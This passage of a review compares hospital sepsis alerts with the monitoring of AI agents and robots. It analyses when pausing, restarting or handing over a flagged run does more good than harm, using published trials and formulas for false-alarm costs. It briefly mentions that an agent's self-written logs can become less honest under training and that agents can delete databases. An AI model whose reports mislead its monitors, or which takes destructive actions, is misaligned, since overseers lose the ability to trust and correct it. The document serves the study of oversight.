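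SCREEN, a trial in five Saudi hospitals, used a much simpler score that triggered an alert when a patient had at least two of three warning signs. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the trial's protocol, describes a stepped-wedge design in which all 45 wards began with hidden alerts and another five wards switched them on every two months, in random order. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that deaths in hospital within 90 days were significantly lower with the alert.

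This design makes the alert more common later in the trial, so the analysis has to separate its effect from everything else that changed over time. That is hard because the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, through the first part of the Covid-19 pandemic. Sepsis screening may also cause harm that death rates don't show. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, a report on the trial, notes that it may increase antibiotic use and infections with resistant bacteria. None of the nine studies that Taj and colleagues reviewed included harms among its planned outcomes.

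### Designing the human response

The success of a three-sign score suggests that the response to an alarm can matter as much as its accuracy. In both SCREEN and the 19 US hospitals, a specific person had to look at each alarm and knew what to do next. In SCREEN, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse (who runs the ward) and the medical team, and both a nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it. The SCREEN hospitals had also trained staff to respond, as NEJM Journal Watch notes. In the US hospitals, remote nurses reviewed the scores every hour and contacted a rapid response team at the patient's hospital if they were concerned.

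With COMPOSER, patients got antibiotics sooner only after alerts where the nurse had chosen the option to notify a doctor immediately, which hints that the response to an alert matters. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for TREWS, because nurses may have chosen that option for the clearest cases. In the trial of warnings about weak hearts, the extra diagnoses seem to have come from more consultations with heart specialists, while the total number of heart scans stayed the same.

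It is less clear whether an alarm should interrupt people. CONCERN used an icon that didn't interrupt, and the most popular suggestion from critics in the Pennsylvania survey was an alert that didn't either. But SCREEN and COMPOSER both required an acknowledgement. None of these studies compared interruptive and non-interruptive versions of the same score. Frequency probably matters a great deal. COMPOSER produced only 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, and nurses dismissed fewer than 6% without acknowledging them. A graded display seems well suited to a risk that changes over hours, with interruptions kept for rare alarms that need an immediate response.

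Recorded reasons for overrides can help a hospital improve an alarm. If doctors often choose "already being treated", the software could stop alerting once treatment begins. If they often choose "not septic", the threshold may be too low. This works only if the list includes doctors' actual reasons and doctors don't click the first option just to close the window. A hospital can check a sample of overrides against patients' charts, as the medication studies did.

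The threshold should also depend on how many alarms the staff can handle. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes a sepsis alert in a Utah emergency department. Before the hospital switched it on, clinicians said they wanted it to catch at least 80% of cases with fewer than 15 false alarms a day. The hospital chose a stricter threshold, which caught 76% of cases with about ten false alarms a day. Allowing 15 a day would have caught about 31 more of the 352 cases over 15 months, but would have added roughly 2,400 false alarms.

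At first, the alert paged the charge nurse an hour after the patient arrived, but clinicians tended to reject alerts that came without a white blood cell count, a common sign of infection. The hospital delayed the alert by half an hour so that more results would be ready. Its accuracy barely improved, but clinicians trusted it more. Brown and colleagues did not test whether the additional responses were worth the lost time.

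The same hospital asked triage nurses, who assess patients on arrival, to consider infection when vital signs were abnormal. The nurses identified 54% of the sepsis cases. The alert found 100 cases that the nurses missed, and the nurses found 22 that the alert missed, so together they caught 83%. This is a good reason to keep a separate human check even when an automated alert catches more cases than people do.

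### How supervising AI agents differs

These lessons don't transfer fully to people who supervise AI agents, because agents can act much faster than patients deteriorate, leaving no time to read an explanation and call a colleague. CONCERN updates its score every hour, and a response to TREWS counted as prompt if it came within three hours. A software agent can delete a database in seconds, and the average warning for the robot arm in *TAIL-Safe* was 0.4 seconds.

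A company running AI agents can also have far more cases than a hospital does. The Utah emergency department saw about 200 patients a day, so it could keep to 15 false alarms a day with a false-alarm rate of about 7%. At the same rate, a company that runs 10,000 agent tasks a day would get about 700 false alarms. Checking them at five minutes each would take nearly 60 hours a day. To keep to 15 false alarms a day, the company would need a false-alarm rate of 0.15%.

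A doctor can override a score because they have examined the patient, but a supervisor of AI agents often sees only the same log the monitor used. Supervisors' overrides may therefore reflect independent knowledge less often, so a high override rate should be more worrying than it is among doctors. CONCERN also has no direct counterpart for AI agents, unless people watch enough runs for their concerns to form a useful signal. And while a nurse records a patient's condition from outside, much of an agent's log is the agent's own account of its work, which training can make less honest.

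Supervisors do have one important advantage, which is that they can often pause an agent while they investigate. A doctor can't pause sepsis.

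## When does acting on an alarm do more good than harm?

An operator who gets an alarm can pause the agent, warn it, restart it or hand its work to someone else. Any of these responses can rescue a failing run or spoil one that was about to succeed, and the alarm's accuracy doesn't determine which effect is larger. *Learn then Bet* (2026) offers statistical guarantees on how often a monitor intervenes needlessly, but notes that an intervention's effect on the rest of the run depends on the application.

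### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran the same agents on the same tasks with and without a critic that could intervene. A recovery is a task that the agent fails alone but completes with the critic, and a disruption is the reverse. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, $r$ the share of those failures that become successes, and $d$ the share of successes that become failures. The critic then changes the success rate by

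$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d.$$

This is positive when $p(r+d) > d$, so intervening helps when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

One test of the rule used ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. In a pilot of 50 tasks with a small Qwen model, interventions recovered about 12% of failures and disrupted about 56% of successes. At those rates, the rule predicts that intervening helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of its tasks (0.56/0.68). The agent failed 89% of the time, so the predicted gain in success rate was $0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56$, or 4.5 percentage points. An agent that failed half of its tasks would lose 22 points at the same rates. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version of the critic raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

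A 50-task pilot gives only a rough estimate of $d$, because at a failure rate of 89% it contains just five or six successes that intervening could disrupt. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend intervening only if the failure rate exceeds the threshold by a safety margin.

### An accurate critic that made an agent worse

The critic in these experiments is a small language model that estimates the probability of failure from a partial run. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94, but this figure pools tasks and may partly reflect differences in their difficulty. When the estimate exceeded 60%, the program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning to the agent's prompt.

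HotPotQA is a set of questions that require combining several facts. On these questions, undoing actions in response to a critic's alarms lowered the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. With the same critic and response, the success rate of an agent built on GLM-4.7 stayed at 70%.

All the disruptions that Vasudev and colleagues found on HotPotQA came from interrupting agents that already had the right answer within their first two steps. One agent immediately identified the star of *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted it, so it started searching, but the critic interrupted the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The MiniMax agent gave no answer in 46% of tasks with the critic, compared with 3% without it.

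Rescaling the critic's probabilities cut its calibration error by about half for two of the three agents, but changed their success rate on HotPotQA by less than two points when the response to an alarm was to undo an action. On ALFWorld, where most runs needed help, the rescaled critic usually did slightly worse because it intervened less often. Vasudev and colleagues also tried six alarm thresholds on one agent, and none made intervening worthwhile. Interrupting that agent just as often, but at random moments, did almost as well as following the critic.

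A critic with 23 times as many parameters was no more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.93 at best. Even a perfect critic that intervened only in runs bound to fail would have raised success on HotPotQA by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points. This suits questions with a checkable answer, but it can't prevent harm that an agent does during a run.

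### The value of a restart

Restarting is a simple response, and its value depends on whether the new attempt succeeds. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show this with a monitor whose accuracy never changes. Suppose half of all runs would fail, and the monitor flags 90% of the failures and 10% of the successes. If a restarted run succeeds with probability $R$, the success rate changes by

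$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times R \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.1 \times (1-R) \;=\; 0.5R - 0.05.$$

The monitor is right 90% of the time whatever $R$ is, but acting on its alarms loses five points if restarts never work and gains 35 points if they work 80% of the time.

Jain and Vedam also tested restarts on coding tasks without a learned monitor. Restarting one model after 16 of its 30 permitted calls appeared to raise success by 2.29 points, but the entire gain came from one unfinished attempt at one task. The same rule lowered another model's success from 69% to 26%, because that model often needed more than 16 calls. They then tried to determine whether continuing or restarting was better for each task and moment. With five attempts per task and a cautious statistical test, they could not tell which was better in any of the 103 comparisons.

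Continuing a run also usually worked better than restarting it in a much larger study, *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which replayed 147,002 recorded coding runs. After 20,000 tokens, a monitor could abandon a run and replace it with another recorded attempt at the same task, with both attempts sharing one token budget. Continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 combinations of agent, budget and threshold. With one agent and a budget of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 46% of tasks, while restarting the less promising half of runs solved 42%. The monitor barely distinguished good attempts from bad ones at the same task, and each restart threw away work that had already used part of the budget.

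A restart can keep some of that work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which the new attempt starts without the old conversation but can inspect the stopped attempt's code edits and apply or ignore them. They compared this with a completely fresh start on 100 coding tasks, using the same alarms. The recovery and disruption rule also works for flagged runs alone if the PPV replaces $p$, and it then gives the lowest PPV at which each response would do more good than harm.

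| | Fresh start | Start with saved edits |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged failures recovered | 20.2% | 28.9% |
| Flagged successes lost | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| PPV needed | 58% | 23% |
| Actual PPV | 59% | 59% |
| Tasks solved (66.6% without a monitor) | 66.8% | 71.8% |

Restarting from scratch after an alarm did barely enough good to offset the harm. Restarting with the saved edits made the same alarms clearly useful, mostly because it lost far fewer good runs. However, it used 44% more tokens than running the agent once, and each new attempt got its own budget, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues made both attempts share one. A larger monitor did not detect failures any better.

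### Trying different responses from the same moment

Overall recovery rates don't show when a response would still have worked. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RESCUE* with simulated robot arms that move household objects. They saved the complete state of the robot and its controller every eight or ten steps. Later they restored each saved state several times, with small random disturbances, both to let the robot continue and to try a scripted recovery. In the recovery, the arm freezes, puts down whatever it is holding, pulls back and then returns control to the policy.

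Let $Q(s_t,a)$ be the chance of finishing the task in the remaining time after response $a$ in state $s_t$. This is an action value, except that the action belongs to the supervisor. The recoverability horizon is the last moment at which some available response has at least an even chance of success:

$$H = \max\{\,t : \max_a Q(s_t,a) \ge 0.5\,\}$$

OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the OpenVLA controller, failed 66 times in scenes that differed from those in its training. In 14 of these runs, the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding from some saved state if it continued, so the original failure was partly bad luck. Adding the scripted recovery raised the number of such runs to 34 and moved the median horizon from step 44 to step 64 of the 220 allowed in each run. The other 32 runs had no recoverable state under either response.

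The script sometimes did worse than letting the robot continue. In two other tests, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened the robot by adding random errors to its movements. Letting it continue led to a recoverable state in 50 of 51 failures in one test and 51 of 87 in the other, while the script did so in 43 and 41. The time left to save a run therefore depends on which response the operator uses.

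Every monitor tested raised most of its alarms after the horizon for continuing. This counts less against the monitors than it seems to, because the horizon usually came so early that an alarm at a random moment would also have been too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures.

### How many false alarms can a robot afford?

*RESCUE* also prices a blunter response, which is to stop the robot, reset the scene and try again. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the time that the robot would have wasted before the run ended. A false alarm causes an unnecessary reset and another attempt. The two balance at a false-alarm rate of

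$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{s\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 - c\,(T_s - t_{fa}) + C_0}.$$

The unit of cost is one reset. Here $p$ is the failure rate, $s$ is the monitor's sensitivity and $c$ is the cost of one step. Failed runs last $T_f$ steps, and correct alarms come at step $t_d$ on average. False alarms come at step $t_{fa}$, in runs that would have finished at step $T_s$. The expected cost of completing a task from a fresh start without a monitor is $C_0$.

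One of the monitors raises an alarm when the robot's hand has barely moved for some time. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.72% of runs, and the monitor caught 87.9% of these failures, at step 133 of 220 on average. False alarms came at step 61.9, in runs that would have ended at step 116. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed that a typical successful run of 97 steps costs a tenth of a reset, which makes $c = 0.1/97$ and $C_0 = 0.297$. The formula gives

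$$f^* = 0.159 \times \frac{0.879 \times 0.00103 \times 87}{1 - 0.056 + 0.297} = 1.01\%.$$

A correct alarm saves 0.09 resets and a false one adds 1.24, so one false alarm cancels the savings from almost 14 correct ones. For every 1,000 successful runs there are 159 failures. The monitor catches 140 of them, which saves enough resets to offset only ten false alarms, but it raised about 72, a rate of 7.25%. Acting on its alarms therefore used 0.08 more resets per completed task than ignoring them. Even a detector that stopped every failure at the first step would do more harm than good if its false-alarm rate exceeded about 3%.

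This monitor's threshold was supposed to limit false alarms to 5%. Another monitor, modelled on SAFE, had the same target but raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs on new tasks, which led to about half a reset per completed task.

The SAFE-style monitor beat never intervening in three of six tests with the weakened robots, which failed more often. Its largest saving was 0.04 resets per task, in a setting where 34% of runs failed. A high failure rate helps because it raises the $p/(1-p)$ term in the formula, which is 0.52 in that setting and 0.16 in the calculation above. Answering alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the monitors' extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, though in the main tests no monitor clearly beat doing nothing. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no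 alarms on the test runs.

The usual accuracy scores did not reveal this. Every failed run in the data reached the 220-step limit, while successful runs ended sooner. A score that only counted elapsed steps therefore had an AUROC of 1.000, although it would be useless for early warning. The hand-movement monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the comparison covered only the early part of each run.

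*RESCUE* assumes the weights it gives to different outcomes rather than measuring them on a working robot. The hand-movement monitor was still not worth using when a successful run was counted as equal to anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, but all of these weights treat failure as lost time.

### Training a monitor on the benefit of intervening

A failure critic estimates what will happen if the agent continues. A supervisor also needs to know what would happen otherwise. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the advantage of intervening at a moment $h$ as the difference between two action values:

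$$\tau(h) = Q_{\text{intervene}}(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$$

Even an exact failure probability isn't always enough to decide whether to hand a run over to an expert or quit. Suppose two runs each have an 82% chance of failing, but an expert who took over would succeed 90% of the time in the first and only 10% in the second. A success is worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, and handing over subtracts 0.05. Continuing is then worth −0.64 in both runs. Handing over is worth 0.75 in the first and −0.85 in the second, so the supervisor should hand over the first run and quit the second.

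To get training data, Zhang and colleagues replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen moment and then tried each of the three options. They measured regret, the average value lost compared with the best of the three results. They changed only what the monitor learned to predict, keeping the inputs, learning method and way of choosing thresholds the same. Regret was 0.51 when the monitor predicted failure, 0.09 when it predicted the value of intervening, and 0.07 when it predicted the values of both intervening and continuing.

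The invented pair of runs was typical. Where the failure score was above 0.7, handing over was the best option in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. Recalibration couldn't separate the two kinds of case, because it changes the scores but keeps their order. In one test it cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged.

The expert in these comparisons was close to ideal. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran 300 new tasks in which GPT-5.4 took over the work.

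| When the agent handed over | Runs handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| When the failure score was high | 48% | 37% |
| When a controller trained on intervention results chose to | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

The controller did better than the failure-based rule with fewer handovers. But the two differed in more than their training targets, and the controller may have gained from quitting at better moments as well as from choosing better handovers. Its advantage also depends on having an intervention that works. The advantage was small on maths problems and unclear on HotPotQA, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its own answer.

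Collecting this kind of data roughly doubles the resources needed to finish each run, though in one test a quarter of the extra trials preserved 92% of the benefit. The larger obstacle is that it requires returning to the same moment and trying something else, which is impossible with a patient.

### Decision curves in medicine

Medical researchers have a standard way to judge a prediction by the decisions it leads to. It is called decision-curve analysis, and Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006. As Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain, it starts with the lowest risk at which a doctor would act, the threshold probability $p_t$. If $p$ is now the share of patients with the disease, the net benefit of a test is

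$$\text{sensitivity}\times p \;-\; \text{false-alarm rate}\times(1-p)\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

The last fraction converts false alarms into the same unit as cases found. A doctor who would order a prostate biopsy at a 10% risk of aggressive cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

In the guide's example, 10% of men have aggressive cancer, and a test catches 40% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 10%. At a threshold of 10%, the test's net benefit is $0.04 - 0.09/9 = 0.03$, which is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men without any unnecessary biopsies. Giving everyone a biopsy has a net benefit of zero. But for someone worried enough about cancer to accept a biopsy at a 2% risk, giving everyone a biopsy has a net benefit of 0.08, compared with 0.04 for the test. A decision curve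 plots these net benefits over the range of reasonable thresholds.

By this formula, an alarm beats doing nothing only if its PPV is above $p_t$, and it beats responding to everyone only if the risk among unflagged patients is below $p_t$. The first Epic sepsis model had a PPV of 12%, and the risk among unflagged patients was 5.4%. Its alert could therefore improve decisions only for a hospital that would accept between about 7 and 17 unnecessary responses to reach one patient with sepsis. A hospital that would accept fewer would do better to ignore the alert, and one that would accept more would do better to respond to everyone.

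The threshold also depends on how well the response works. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking if a patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%, but if it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. This is close to the recovery and disruption rule, with prevented heart attacks as recoveries and side effects as disruptions.

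A model's net benefit can disappear when it is used on new patients. In *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis*, a model for septic shock had a net benefit of 0.34 at its best threshold in the development data, but about zero in a later group of patients.

### When a failure does real damage

The agent and robot studies count every failure as a lost task or lost time. If a harmful failure is instead $C$ times as bad as a disrupted task, the failure rate needed to justify intervening falls from $d/(r+d)$ to

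$$\frac{d}{d + rC}.$$

With the ALFWorld rates and $C = 100$, it falls from 82% to 4.5%.

The same change raises the false-alarm rate that a robot's owner should accept. Suppose every failure that nobody stops in the *RESCUE* example also causes damage worth $D$ resets, and every correct alarm comes in time to prevent it. Each correct alarm then saves $D$ more. The cost of a false alarm also rises, by $D\,p/(1-p)$, because the new attempt might fail and cause damage too. With everything else unchanged, the break-even rates are:

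| Damage per unstopped failure | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 1 reset | 10.9% |
| 10 resets | 50% |
| 100 resets | 82% |

The hand-movement monitor has a false-alarm rate of 7.25% and does more harm than good if failures only waste time. It becomes worthwhile once each failure does damage equivalent to more than about 0.6 resets. Most accidents that people worry about would do far more damage than that, so the negative results in *RESCUE* provide little evidence about monitors for dangerous failures.

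The break-even rate never rises above 88%, the monitor's sensitivity, however severe the damage. This is because at that rate the alarm stops good runs as often as bad ones, so stopping a run only replaces it with an equally risky attempt. If the damage is very severe, the owner may do better not to use the robot for the task.

The table's assumption that alarms come in time is optimistic. If only a quarter of the correct alarms came before the damage, a failure would have to be more than about 3.3 times as bad as a reset for the same monitor to be worth using. An intervention can also cause harm, as when a guardrail blocks the output of an agent that is steering a car. If the failures an intervention causes are as harmful as those it prevents, $C$ applies to both and the threshold goes back to $d/(r+d)$.

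### Rare harms and disputed costs

Robots in the example failed in about one run in seven, but serious harm should be much rarer. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a detector as accurate as the first Epic model would raise about 500 false alarms for every true one. Acting on its alarms makes sense only if preventing one harmful run outweighs the harm done by 500 unnecessary responses. If the response worked only 12% of the time, as in the ALFWorld pilot, the harmful run would have to be more than 4,000 times as bad as an unnecessary response.

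People may disagree about such a ratio by far more than that. Suppose a company thinks preventing a certain harm is worth 100 unnecessary interruptions, and a regulator thinks it is worth 10,000. If the response always works, the company should ignore the alarm and the regulator should insist on responding to it. More data about this alarm would not settle their disagreement, but a better alarm might, because one with a PPV above 1% would be worth answering by either standard.

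Even the harm from a false alarm is uncertain. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) defines the value of an alarm policy for language-model agents as its benefits minus its harms, but does not measure the harm from false alarms in any application. That harm may also grow with the number of alarms. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human reviewers who become less reliable as alarms pile up, much like doctors with alert fatigue. In this model, a false alarm takes up the reviewer's time and also makes the reviewer more likely to miss a real alarm. This limits how far an operator should lower the alarm threshold, even when the possible harm is catastrophic.

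You can't measure how well a response prevents rare harm from a small pilot. If one run in 10,000 causes harm, a pilot of 50 tasks will almost certainly contain no harmful runs. The method Jain and Vedam use for events that never occur in a sample requires about 4,400 harmless runs to show that harm occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000. Measuring the recovery rate requires even more, since it would take about half a million runs to collect 50 harmful ones at a rate of one in 10,000.

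*Removable Defects* (2026) argues that an alarm threshold must change with the stakes, and that a well-run system produces few catastrophes to learn from because it escalates dangerous cases first. Training data then has to come from history, simulation or other agents' failures. Estimates of the recovery rate would have to come from the same sources, and a response that works in a simulator may fail in the real world. The disruption rate is much easier to measure, because an operator can interrupt a random sample of ordinary runs and count how many still succeed.
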